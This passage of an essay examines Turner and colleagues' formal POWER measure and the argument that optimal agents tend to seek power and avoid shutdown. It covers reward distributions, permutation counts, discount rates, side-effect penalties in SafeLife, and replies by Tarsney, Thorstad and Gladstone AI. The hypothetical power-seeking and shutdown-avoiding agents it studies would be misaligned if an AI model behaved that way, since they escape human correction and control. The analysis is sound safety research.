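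Turner and colleagues also describe the distribution as someone's prior beliefs about the agent's reward function. A forecaster may know where a system will operate but not its exact rewards, perhaps because developers often add extra rewards for partial progress or exploring. POWER is then the forecaster's estimate of how well an optimal agent would do from a given state. For a trained AI system, the forecaster would also need evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

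On this reading, an agent's POWER depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an agent is in the lower-right state, and a forecaster who started with uniform IID beliefs learns that the agent wants only to be shut down. The agent's POWER falls from 2/3 to 0, although it can still reach all the same states. On the dispositional view of power, which Turner and colleagues use to motivate the measure, an agent shouldn't lose power just because someone learns what it wants. A forecaster's distribution is therefore better suited to predicting an agent's success than to describing its general ability.

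A company could instead weight goals by how likely it is to assign them. POWER would then measure how useful the agent would be for the company's next task, if the company could still direct it. This distribution would suit an agent that has to act before it learns its goal, and would have far more structure than IID rewards. AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Turner about a world full of gas particles, in which people would care about side effects on temperature and pressure but not on the position of each molecule. Turner answered that instead of either kind of goal, he would use goals of the same type as the agent's real task, which would probably divide the world into objects.

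A distribution of assigned tasks still describes what the agent can do, which may differ from what its owners can do. Turner gave the example of a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than a person. Using such a distribution also assumes that the designers can express the tasks they have in mind. Turner and colleagues accept that designers' intentions are information about an agent's likely goal, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

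Another option is to favour simple goals, for example by halving a goal's weight for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. POWER then measures the ability to achieve goals with short descriptions. Patternless lists of rewards get little weight, but the weights depend on the description language. In the earlier example, the three goals reward shutdown, lower right and upper right, with original rewards of 1. If the shutdown goal takes two digits to describe and the others take four each, their probabilities are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Shutdown then has a POWER of 2/3 and the lower-right state has 1/3. In a language where all three descriptions are equally long, shutdown has 1/3 and the lower-right state has 2/3.

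### Whether the choice makes POWER arbitrary

A critic can object that we learn little about the world from a measure this flexible. Someone who wants shutdown to outrank both rooms only has to add 0.17 to its reward, and someone who wants the opposite can leave the bonus out. A claim that one state has more POWER than another, made without stating the reward distribution, would then reflect the assumptions of whoever made it. The objection is especially serious for claims about AI systems that don't exist yet, because we can't estimate a distribution from a record of their goals.

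Defenders of POWER can reply that ability is always relative to some range of goals. We assume such a range even when we make the everyday judgement that a prisoner has little power. A cost-of-living index similarly depends on a basket of goods, and two cities can swap ranks when the basket changes from a student's shopping to a family's. The index is still informative to someone who knows what is in the basket and has reason to care about those goods.

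This reply succeeds when there are independent grounds for the distribution, such as a company's list of likely tasks. It doesn't justify choosing uniform IID rewards for ease of calculation and then treating the result as a fact about agents in general. A general claim needs either a defence of one distribution or a comparison that holds across many. Turner and colleagues take the second approach, comparing states under every reassignment of a distribution's rewards to different states.

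### Auxiliary goals in a side-effects experiment

Turner had to make a practical choice of this kind in his work on attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other, "auxiliary" goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for a task such as creating grey cells in marked areas, and loses none for destroying fragile green patterns along the way. The paper measured side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent.

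The method replaces the task reward $R(s,a)$ with

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value attainable for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The experiment penalized changes in attainable value and did not measure POWER. If an action raises the attainable value of one auxiliary goal by 1 and lowers another's by 1, their average stays the same, but the average absolute change is 1, so the agent still receives a penalty. The training used learned estimates of these values because exact optimal values were infeasible to compute.

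In earlier tests on small grids, Turner had assigned random rewards to individual states. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent would need an enormous amount of experience to learn the value of such a goal. The researchers instead tried two kinds of auxiliary goal with more structure. For one, they trained a neural network, called an encoder, to compress the game screen into a single number and used that number as the reward. For the other, they used a random weighted sum of the values in a lower-resolution screen. Neither goal contained any information about which side effects to avoid.

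| Task | Side effects with the encoder goal, relative to no penalty | Side effects with the random weighted sum, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Similar to another unpenalized agent |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About 100% |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Slightly higher than with the encoder |
| Create grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 52% |

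The encoder goal did better on every task, with the largest advantage on the first, where the researchers had tuned their settings. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the random weighted sum also removed almost half of the side effects. Turner and colleagues concluded that the method works, to varying extents, for a wide range of uninformative goals. An agent with a cruder penalty for any change to the initial state caused fewer side effects than the encoder method on two of the tasks without randomly appearing cells, but it earned less reward.

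The researchers also varied the number of auxiliary goals from one to eight, and tried encoders that compressed the screen into as many as 64 numbers. One goal based on a single number worked well. To their surprise, four or eight goals gave poor results, and encoders that produced more numbers usually led to more side effects. They suspected that destroying a green pattern lowers the attainable value of many goals at once, in which case the damage would show up in the attainable value of almost any single goal. That would be a strong correlation between the attainable values of different goals, rather than between the rewards of different states.

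The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of goals, because the goals also differed in how easy they were to learn. Auxiliary goals based on more numbers were harder to learn, so the agent probably had worse estimates of their value and received a less meaningful penalty. Results also varied considerably between sets of randomly generated levels. In a summary post also titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner listed several remaining puzzles, including why a single auxiliary goal had been enough in SafeLife when a much smaller grid with one movable box had needed more than five.

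## Comparisons that hold for all or most distributions

Some comparisons of POWER have the same result under every reward distribution. Suppose a traveller can wait at a bus stop that serves two towns or at a station that serves five. If the station's five towns include the bus stop's two, the station is at least as good a place to wait, whichever town the traveller wants. If the two places have no town in common, the station is worse for a traveller who wants one of the bus stop's towns, but it still serves more of the possible destinations. If a train from the station might end up in either of two towns, counting towns is no longer enough to determine which place is better.

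Comparisons between states fall into the same three groups: one state's options include the other's, one state's options contain a relabelled copy of the other's, or neither state's options contain the other's or a relabelled copy of them.

### Options that include another state's options

Recall that $W(s)$ is the set of weight lists available from state $s$. If every weight list available from $s'$ is also available from $s$, then

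$$\max_{\mathbf{w}\in W(s)}\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}\ \ge\ \max_{\mathbf{w}\in W(s')}\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{r},$$

$$\text{and so}\quad\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\ \ge\ \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\quad\text{for every }\mathcal{D}.$$

The first line is true because extra options can't lower a maximum, and averaging over reward functions then gives the second.

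In the two-room environment, an agent at the start can shut down on the next step and stay there, which gives it the same future as an agent that has already shut down. The start state therefore has at least as much POWER as the shutdown state under every distribution. Adding a bonus to the shutdown reward, or stating the shutdown goal in larger units, can at most make the two states' POWER equal.

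The match doesn't have to be exact, because the comparison can leave out dominated options and include mixtures of available ones. This also shows why no distribution ranks the upper-left state above the lower-left one. At $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that starts in the upper-left state and alternates has a weight of 0.53 on the lower state and 0.47 on the upper one. No single option from the lower-left state gives these weights, but a mixture of one tenth "stay" and nine tenths "alternate" does, so their score can never exceed the better of those two options' scores.

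The lower-right state's options don't include shutdown, because no path leads out of the room. If we add an off switch to that state, an action that leads to shutdown, its options include all of the shutdown state's, and shutdown can't have higher POWER under any distribution. In the earlier examples, a bonus for shutting down put shutdown ahead only because an agent in the right room couldn't collect it.

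In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney applies similar reasoning to survival. A destroyed agent can have no further effect on the world. If a surviving agent could produce the same result by doing nothing, survival keeps that option and usually adds others. Free information also preserves an agent's options, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney accepts that such clear cases are rare, because most real choices close off something that the alternative would have left open.

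### Options that contain a relabelled copy

The lower-left and lower-right states share no options, since each leads only to its own room. But their options have the same structure, except that the right room has one more, which is to settle in the upper state.

To make this exact, Turner and colleagues use a permutation $\phi$, a relabelling of the states. Here it swaps lower left with lower right and upper left with upper right, which turns the lower-left state's options into two of the lower-right state's three options. In their terms, $s$ contains a copy of the options of $s'$ if some permutation turns every option of $s'$ into an option of $s$. The permutation may only swap pairs of states and leave the rest alone, so applying it twice restores the original labels.

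Swapping the rewards in the same way reverses any preference for the left. For example, the earlier goal that rewards only the two left-room states becomes one that rewards only the two right-room states.

The same argument works for whole distributions. Suppose the lower-left state has more POWER under $\mathcal{D}$, and let $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution with the rewards swapped. Then

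$$\text{POWER}_{\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}}(\text{left})\ \le\ \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{right})\ <\ \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{left})\ \le\ \text{POWER}_{\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}}(\text{right})$$

where "left" and "right" stand for the two lower states. The middle inequality is the assumption. The last one holds because the swap gives the right room the rewards that the left room had, and the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left. The first inequality follows in the same way, with the swap run in reverse. The lower-right state therefore has more POWER under $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$.

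Every distribution that favours the lower-left state thus has a partner that favours the lower-right one. No two distributions share a partner, because swapping the rewards back recovers the original. The distributions that favour the left therefore can't outnumber those that favour the right.

### Counting over an orbit

The orbit of a distribution is the set of all distributions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues say that $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for "most" distributions when, in every orbit,

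$$\#\{\mathcal{D}':\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s)>\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s')\}\ \ge\ \#\{\mathcal{D}':\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s)<\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s')\}$$

where # stands for the number of distributions $\mathcal{D}'$ in that orbit with the stated property. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because ties don't count for either side and an even split is enough.

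Turner et al.'s Proposition 6.6 states that if $s$ contains a copy of the non-dominated options of $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most distributions, at every discount rate. If $s$ also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse claim fails whenever $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so in some orbits more distributions give $s$ greater POWER than give $s'$ greater POWER.

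The smallest useful orbit in the two-room environment contains eight goals, each giving a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. This table shows the POWER of three states under each goal at $\gamma=0.9$.

| State with a reward of 1 | Shutdown | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper left | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
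| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Start, left entry or right entry (three goals) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower-right state beats shutdown under two goals, loses to it under one, and ties with it under five. The lower-right and lower-left states each beat the other under two goals and tie under four. The lower-left state's second win is by a smaller margin, but margins don't affect the count.

In other orbits, the lower-right state does have more POWER than the lower-left one more often than it has less. For example, a goal may give 1 in one state, 0.6 in another and 0 in the rest. Of the 56 ways to place those two rewards, the lower-right state has more POWER in 24 and less in 20, and the two states tie in 12. The extra option matters when the upper-left state has the reward of 1 and a right-room state has 0.6, because collecting 0.6 at every step is then better than collecting 1 every second step.

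The lead over shutdown grows with the number of states where the agent can settle. If all rewards are different and the agent can reach $n$ such states in one step, the best of them beats the shutdown reward in $n/(n+1)$ of all permutations. That is two thirds for the lower-right state and ten elevenths for a state with ten such options. Proposition 6.6 guarantees only that at least as many permutations favor the state as favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps must have a stronger tendency than one with a single swap.

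The lower-right state has at least as much POWER as shutdown under every IID reward distribution. Permuting independent draws from a single distribution leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. If shutdown had more POWER under that member, it would have more POWER across the whole orbit, which the orbit result rules out. For example, if each state independently has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gives 0, shutdown's POWER is 0.01 and the lower-right state's is 0.0199. If the chance is 99%, the values are 0.99 and 0.9999. The same inequality holds for correlated rewards if permuting the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

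### Unequal weights and joint rankings

The distribution a forecaster believes in can be an exception in its orbit. Suppose the forecaster gives the shutdown goal a probability of 0.65 and each of the other seven single-state goals a probability of 0.05. Shutdown's POWER is then 0.65 and the lower-right state's is 0.10, although twice as many goals favour the lower-right state. If all eight goals were equally likely, shutdown's POWER would be 1/8 and the lower-right state's would be 2/8. Shutdown ranks higher if its goal has a probability above 2/9 and the other seven goals share the rest equally.

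The orbit of the forecaster's distribution contains eight distributions, each of which assigns probability 0.65 to a different goal. The lower-right state has more POWER under seven of them. The eighth represents the forecaster's actual beliefs, so the seven-to-one count is no reason for the forecaster to change the ranking.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" gives every member of an orbit the same weight, even though some members may be more likely in practice. This problem remains even when the majority is large. For example, if each goal gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, and the goal that rewards shutdown has more than half the probability, then shutdown ranks above any state that can't reach it. This is true even if that state has a higher value than shutdown under a million other goals.

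According to another footnote, separate comparisons should not be joined into a chain. Proposition 6.6 shows that lower left has at least as much POWER as shutdown for most distributions, and that lower right has at least as much as lower left for most distributions. The two majorities may contain different distributions, so the two comparisons need not hold together for most distributions. Of the 56 ways to place rewards of 1 and 0.6, 43 give lower left at least as much POWER as shutdown and 36 give lower right at least as much as lower left, but only 26, fewer than half, do both.

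### When neither state contains a copy

Suppose two junctions, Exclude and Favour, each lead to the same three terminal states. At Exclude, the agent rules out one state and ends up in each of the other two with probability 1/2. At Favour, it picks one state and ends up there with probability 3/5, or in each of the other two with probability 1/5.

Let each terminal state's reward be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The two junctions then have the following POWER.

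| Chance that a state has a reward of 1 | Exclude | Favour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.150 | 0.168 |
| 90% | 0.986 | 0.940 |

The ranking of the two junctions changes at $p=1/3$. The agent gains more by raising the chance of reaching a particular good state when good states are rare, and by ruling out a bad state when bad states are rare. If either junction contained a copy of the other's options, it would have at least as much POWER as the other under every IID distribution. The ranking reverses between two IID distributions, so neither junction contains such a copy.

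This example adapts a proof by Tarsney, whose model doesn't use rewards at each step. His agent moves through a finite decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery (a probability distribution over the outcomes), and the agent picks the available lottery with the highest expected utility. Tarsney models ignorance of the agent's goals with a random utility function. Its distribution stays the same when the outcomes are permuted, excludes no range of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent among all the outcomes.

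Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can give an agent more power than another, and asks which position an agent with unknown goals would choose. POWER instead measures how well the agent would do on average.

| How the more powerful position's lotteries relate to the other's | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| They include all of the other's lotteries and more | More likely to choose the more powerful position |
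| They include all of the other's lotteries with room to spare in every direction | Chooses the more powerful position with probability 1 |
| They include a permuted copy of the other's lotteries and more | At least as likely to choose the more powerful position |
| They include a permuted copy of the other's lotteries with room to spare in every direction | More likely to choose the more powerful position |

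The third row gives a weaker guarantee than the first because an extra lottery may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the position offering it anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The second lottery on the lower path benefits only agents that would go down without it, so the two directions are equally likely.

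All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could match the likelier choice under every symmetric distribution of goals. His proof contrasts an "easy to please" agent, which finds all outcomes but one good and would choose Exclude, with a "hard to please" agent, which wants just one outcome and would choose Favour. One could still score every position, for example by the agent's average power to bring about an event, but the position with the higher score wouldn't always be the likelier choice.

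POWER gives a complete ranking because it starts from a specified distribution of goals. Tarsney's result suggests that this distribution is necessary, at least for ranking pairs like Exclude and Favour. Assuming IID rewards isn't enough to rank those junctions without also choosing the single distribution from which every state's reward is drawn.

Absolute power is an exception. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty has every lottery available, so no other position is better for any goal. In Turner's model, this corresponds to a state from which the agent can reach any state in one step and stay there. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, which makes the comparison informative if future AI systems have a good chance of obtaining it. The comparison would be less informative in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky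 and rules out other things an agent might want.

### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to drawing conclusions about an agent from facts about permuted versions of its goal. He considers an agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3, both left-room states at 2, both right-room states at 1 and everything else at 0, and so shuts itself down. Of the 1,680 distinct ways to rearrange those values, 1,020 give the lower-right state more POWER than shutdown, 470 give it less and 190 give a tie. But the rearrangements have no effect on what the agent does, because it acts on the values it has.

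Thorstad reads the count as an argument that the agent is lucky to want shutdown, since slightly different training could have given it one of the other arrangements. He doubts that this follows for an agent that can learn values and has had reasonable training. He compares it to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A different upbringing would not easily have reversed these values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that put the highest value on a crime from one of two to 18 of 24, but it does not make him more likely to commit a crime.

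The objection is sound when we know the agent's goal or enough about how the agent acquired it. Counts over permutations are more useful to someone who has no such information. If nothing distinguishes one state from another as a possible goal, there is no reason to give a goal more weight than its permuted versions. The resulting distribution doesn't change when the states are permuted, so its orbit has one member and the ranking in Proposition 6.6 must hold. That conclusion still depends on which situations the model treats as separate states. Thorstad exploits this dependence in his "Dreamland" example by replacing shutdown with a large network of harmless states.

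Turner and colleagues make their claim about arbitrary reward functions only for cases with no prior information, which includes information about designers' intentions. They and Thorstad therefore agree that permuted goals needn't be equally likely. But Thorstad expects even imperfect training to make a capable agent prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues are less confident that it would. Counting permutations can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on which goals training produces.

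Weaker information, such as the earlier rule of halving a goal's weight for each extra binary digit in its description, can also outweigh the count. One can describe any of the other seven single-state goals by starting from the shutdown goal and naming the state to swap with shutdown. If that takes three more digits and no shorter description exists, each swapped goal has an eighth of the shutdown goal's weight. The two goals that favour the right room together have a quarter of the shutdown goal's weight, so shutdown has more POWER than the lower-right state.

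## How the discount rate changes the ranking

When one state's options include another's, or a relabelled copy of them, the comparison of their POWER holds at every discount rate. Other pairs of states can swap places in the ranking as $\gamma$ changes, even if the environment and the reward distribution stay the same. A state's POWER depends mainly on the next states available from it when $\gamma$ is low, and on where the agent can end up when $\gamma$ is high.

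### The two limits

As $\gamma$ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the next step. In his thesis, Turner shows that POWER becomes the average of the best expected reward one step ahead:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,0)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[R(s')\right]\right]$$

The start of the two-room environment has three possible next states, the two entries and shutdown, so under uniform IID rewards its POWER at this limit is 3/4. The entries count as much as shutdown, even though the agent can spend only one step in them.

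As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weight spreads over so many steps that the first ten or the first thousand make no difference. Only the long-run average reward matters. Turner and colleagues describe each possible long run by a recurrent state distribution, which lists the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. POWER at this limit is the average, over reward functions, of the best long-run reward:

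$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,1)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{r}\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{d}\in\text{RSD}(s)}\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{r}\right]$$

Here $\text{RSD}(s)$ is the set of recurrent state distributions available from $s$. From the start, an agent can settle in shutdown, lower left, lower right or upper right, or alternate within either room. In all of these cases, the agent spends a zero share of its long-run time in the entries, so their rewards no longer affect POWER.

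| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Upper left | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| Lower left | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| Lower right | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When $\gamma$ is near 0, the lower-left and lower-right states tie because each gives the agent a choice of two next states. As $\gamma$ rises, the lower-left state falls behind because the agent can't stay in the upper-left state. The upper-left state has only one next state, so it ties with shutdown when $\gamma$ is near 0. It pulls ahead as $\gamma$ rises, because having to go down first matters less.

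### A reversal between two states

Suppose the agent can move from state P to any of five states, all of which lead to the same terminal state. From state Q, it can move to only one state, but from there it can choose among three terminal states. P offers more choice on the next step, while Q offers more choice in the long run.

Under uniform IID rewards, the agent at P collects the best of five rewards on the next step, which averages 5/6, and then the terminal state's reward forever, which averages 1/2. The agent at Q collects a single reward that averages 1/2 and then the best of three, which averages 3/4. The next step has weight $1-\gamma$ and all later steps together have weight $\gamma$, so

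$$\text{POWER}(P,\gamma)=\tfrac{5}{6}(1-\gamma)+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma,\qquad \text{POWER}(Q,\gamma)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)+\tfrac{3}{4}\gamma$$

| Discount rate | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 4/7 (about 0.571) | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| Near 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

P has more POWER than Q when $\gamma$ is below 4/7 and less when it is above. Neither state's options can therefore contain a copy of the other's, because Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.6 would then give the same order at every discount rate under uniform IID rewards. Proposition 6.12 has a weaker condition that applies at the upper limit, $\gamma=1$, and compares only the recurrent state distributions. Q offers three of these and P offers one, so Q has at least as much POWER as P at that limit for most reward distributions.

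POWER is continuous in $\gamma$, so a state with strictly more POWER than another at $\gamma=1$ also has more at discount rates close enough to 1, but no single cutoff works for every environment. If the agent at Q has to walk through a corridor of $\ell$ states before choosing a terminal state, Q's POWER is $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}\gamma^{\ell}$. Q then overtakes P at $\gamma \approx 0.85$ when the corridor has 10 states and at $\gamma \approx 0.97$ when it has 100.

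The crossing point also depends on the reward distribution. If each state has a reward of 1 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, P and Q cross at about 0.644, compared with 0.571 under uniform rewards. At $\gamma=0.6$, Q therefore ranks first under uniform rewards, but P ranks first under these rarer ones. If the chance of a reward is 90%, the crossing point is about 0.502. For any IID distribution in which rewards vary, the crossing point lies between 1/2 and 2/3, because each additional draw raises the average maximum by less than the one before.

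A state's POWER can also rise and then fall as $\gamma$ increases. Turner considers a state from which the agent chooses among two states, then among three, and then enters a single terminal state. With uniform rewards, its POWER is $\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{12}\gamma-\frac{1}{4}\gamma^2$. This rises to 0.674 at $\gamma=1/6$ because the choice among three states gets more weight, then falls toward 1/2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the terminal state gets nearly all the weight.

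Turner also states that the ranking of all states eventually stops changing as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This is true for any distribution over finitely many reward functions. Each reward function's optimal policy changes only finitely often as $\gamma$ varies, and between those changes POWER is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, so two states can swap places only finitely often. His proof for general distributions relies only on POWER changing at a bounded rate as $\gamma$ varies, which isn't enough because two curves that change at a bounded rate can still cross infinitely many times.

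### Moves that the agent can undo

P and Q end up far apart because their terminal states are permanent. If an agent can go back and forth between two states, the difference in their POWER has to shrink as $\gamma$ rises. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues says that if $s$ and $s'$ can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

$$\left|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right|\le(1-\gamma)(c-b)$$

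To see why, suppose $s$ has more POWER. An agent in $s'$ can move to $s$ and act optimally from there. It receives at least $b$ on arrival, with weight $1-\gamma$, and what follows has weight $\gamma$. The POWER of $s'$ is therefore at least $(1-\gamma)b+\gamma\,\text{POWER}(s)$, which is below $\text{POWER}(s)$ by at most $(1-\gamma)(\text{POWER}(s)-b)$. No state's POWER can exceed $c$, which gives the result.

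The two states of the left room meet the condition. At $\gamma=0.9$ with rewards between 0 and 1, the proposition limits the difference in their POWER to 0.1, and the actual difference is about 0.009. The lower-left and lower-right states don't meet the condition because no path connects the rooms, and the difference in their POWER grows to 0.083.

If rewards lie between $b$ and $c$ and the agent needs $k$ steps to get from either of two states to the other, the states' POWER can differ by at most $(1-\gamma^k)(c-b)$. For states 20 steps apart and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 0.18 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.02 at $\gamma=0.999$. Turner proves that if every state can reach every other, all states have the same POWER at $\gamma=1$. This holds for structured reward distributions as well as IID ones, so the distribution then affects how high POWER is but can't make one state rank above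 another.

A better position in such an environment still has some value to a patient agent. Near $\gamma=1$, starting in the lower-left state instead of the upper-left one adds an average of about 0.08 to total discounted reward. POWER averages this one-off gain over time steps, so the gain becomes negligible once the agent gives weight to enough future steps.

### Experiments in grid mazes

*Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*, a post Gladstone AI published in October 2022, maps POWER in small grid worlds. In its opening summary, Edouard Harris reports that POWER concentrates in fewer and more central positions as the agent becomes more farsighted.

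In these gridworlds, an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Each cell's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, and the optimal policies were found by value iteration. In a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. The agent can reach any cell from the centre within two steps, while opposite corners are four steps apart.

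The researchers then mapped a maze at several discount rates between 0.01 and 0.99. At 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends. All junctions had roughly the same POWER, wherever they were. The formula for $\gamma$ near 0 predicts this pattern. An agent in a dead end can stay or go back, so it has two possible next cells and a POWER of 2/3. In a corridor it has three possible next cells and a POWER of 3/4, and at a junction of three paths it has four and a POWER of 4/5.

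At $\gamma=0.99$, the location of a junction mattered. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of next cells. The agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom-right corner of the maze from one, but at most 7 to reach any cell from the other. The two had about the same POWER at $\gamma=0.01$, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the highest values were in a few central cells. The researchers found the same change from local to global effects in an irregular grid of 220 cells, mapped at discount rates of 0.1 and 0.99.

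The concentration of POWER is relative. If the agent can retrace every move, the POWER of any cell in the maze differs from that of the second junction by at most $1-0.99^7$, or about 0.07, at $\gamma=0.99$, and by at most 0.007 at $\gamma=0.999$. The animation of POWER across discount rates scales its colours from the lowest to the highest value within each frame, so a small difference in one frame can look as striking as a large one in another.

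Harris suggests that the concentration may point to competition between farsighted agents, which might all want the same few cells, but he considers it hard to draw firm conclusions from single-agent experiments. The limits on POWER differences are another reason for caution, because a patient agent loses little by being outside those cells if it can always come back. Competition would matter more if one agent could permanently shut another out of part of the maze.

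A longer planning horizon can lower a state's POWER, as the lower-left state's decline from 0.667 to 0.583 shows. Harris also writes that POWER always increases with the planning horizon, because a farsighted agent can consider more options. This is true in his mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell. It leaves a cell only when the future elsewhere is at least as good on average, so giving more weight to later steps can't lower its score.

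### What gaining POWER can mean

At the limit $\gamma=1$, an agent in a deterministic environment can never increase its POWER. Turner proves that if $s$ can reach $s'$ with certainty, $s'$ has no more POWER than $s$ at this limit. The agent in $s$ can go to $s'$ first, and the rewards along the way don't affect its long-run average reward, so any average it could achieve from $s'$ it can also achieve from $s$. In the two-room environment, POWER falls from about 0.81 at the start to 0.667 if the agent goes right, 0.583 if it goes left and 0.5 if it shuts down.

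This conflicts with how people ordinarily talk about gaining power. A student who is certain to become a surgeon after ten years of training already has as much POWER at $\gamma=1$ as she will have when she qualifies, because the ten years have no weight in the calculation.

Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER-seeking still makes sense here because it compares the available actions with each other, not with the agent's present position. At this limit, the action that seeks the most POWER is the one that gives up the least, so going right seeks more POWER than shutting down even though both reduce it.

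At discount rates below 1, POWER can rise from one step to the next, because being able to reach a good position later is worth less than being there now. At $\gamma=0.9$, the agent's POWER is 0.725 in state Q and rises to 0.75 when it takes its only available step. With rewards between $b$ and $c$, a step whose result is certain can raise POWER by at most $(1-\gamma)(c-b)$, so a very patient agent can gain POWER only gradually.

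Luck can also raise POWER, even at $\gamma=1$. Suppose every action in a state leads with equal probability to a state with POWER 0.9 or one with POWER 0.5. The current state's POWER at $\gamma=1$ is then 0.7, so the agent gains or loses 0.2, depending on luck. No action can raise expected POWER at this limit.

If POWER counts only the policies an agent knows, the agent can also gain POWER by learning. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has five terminal states, two on the left and three on the right. Two of the right-hand states are hard to find, because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. An agent that knows nothing acts at random, so with uniform IID rewards and $\gamma=1$ its score from the start state is 1/2. The score rises to 3/4 after it finds the three easy terminal states, and to 5/6 if it ever finds all five. While the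 other two are hidden, the left side ranks above the right, at 2/3 to 1/2, whereas under ordinary POWER the right side ranks first, at 3/4 to 2/3.

A reader of the Gladstone AI post raised the same problem about human lives, asking whether babies have more power than adults, since every decision closes off some options. Harris thought the reasoning was right and proposed testing it by adding a death state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns and can never leave. At $\gamma=1$, the baby, the adult and the dead would all have the same POWER, because every life ends in the same terminal state. At lower discount rates the result would depend on the details, since a baby has more futures open but has to wait years for most of them. The limit $\gamma=1$ is therefore a poor model of an agent whose life has a known end.

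The reader also asked about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Harris expected its POWER to rise while it turned the Earth into computing hardware, which would serve many different goals, and to fall as it turned everything into paperclips. He suggested checking this by plotting POWER along an agent's path. In a deterministic environment, POWER can rise in the first phase only if $\gamma$ is below 1, because at $\gamma = 1$ the untouched Earth already has at least as much POWER as the hardware. Harris said the end state would have zero POWER, but a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2 under uniform IID rewards.

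### Choosing a discount rate for an unknown agent

An analyst who wants to predict what an agent will do should use the agent's own discount rate. If the analyst instead wants to know how useful a position would be to someone who takes over the agent later, that person's time horizon is more relevant. If the analyst has to guess the discount rate, POWER is open to the same objection as empowerment, that its time horizon is arbitrary.

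Watching the agent may not help, even if it behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function $R$ and discount rate $\gamma$, and any other rate $\gamma^*$ strictly between 0 and 1, another reward function $R'$ produces exactly the same optimal policies at $\gamma^*$:

$$R'(s)=V_R^*(s,\gamma)-\gamma^*\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[V_R^*(s',\gamma)\right]$$

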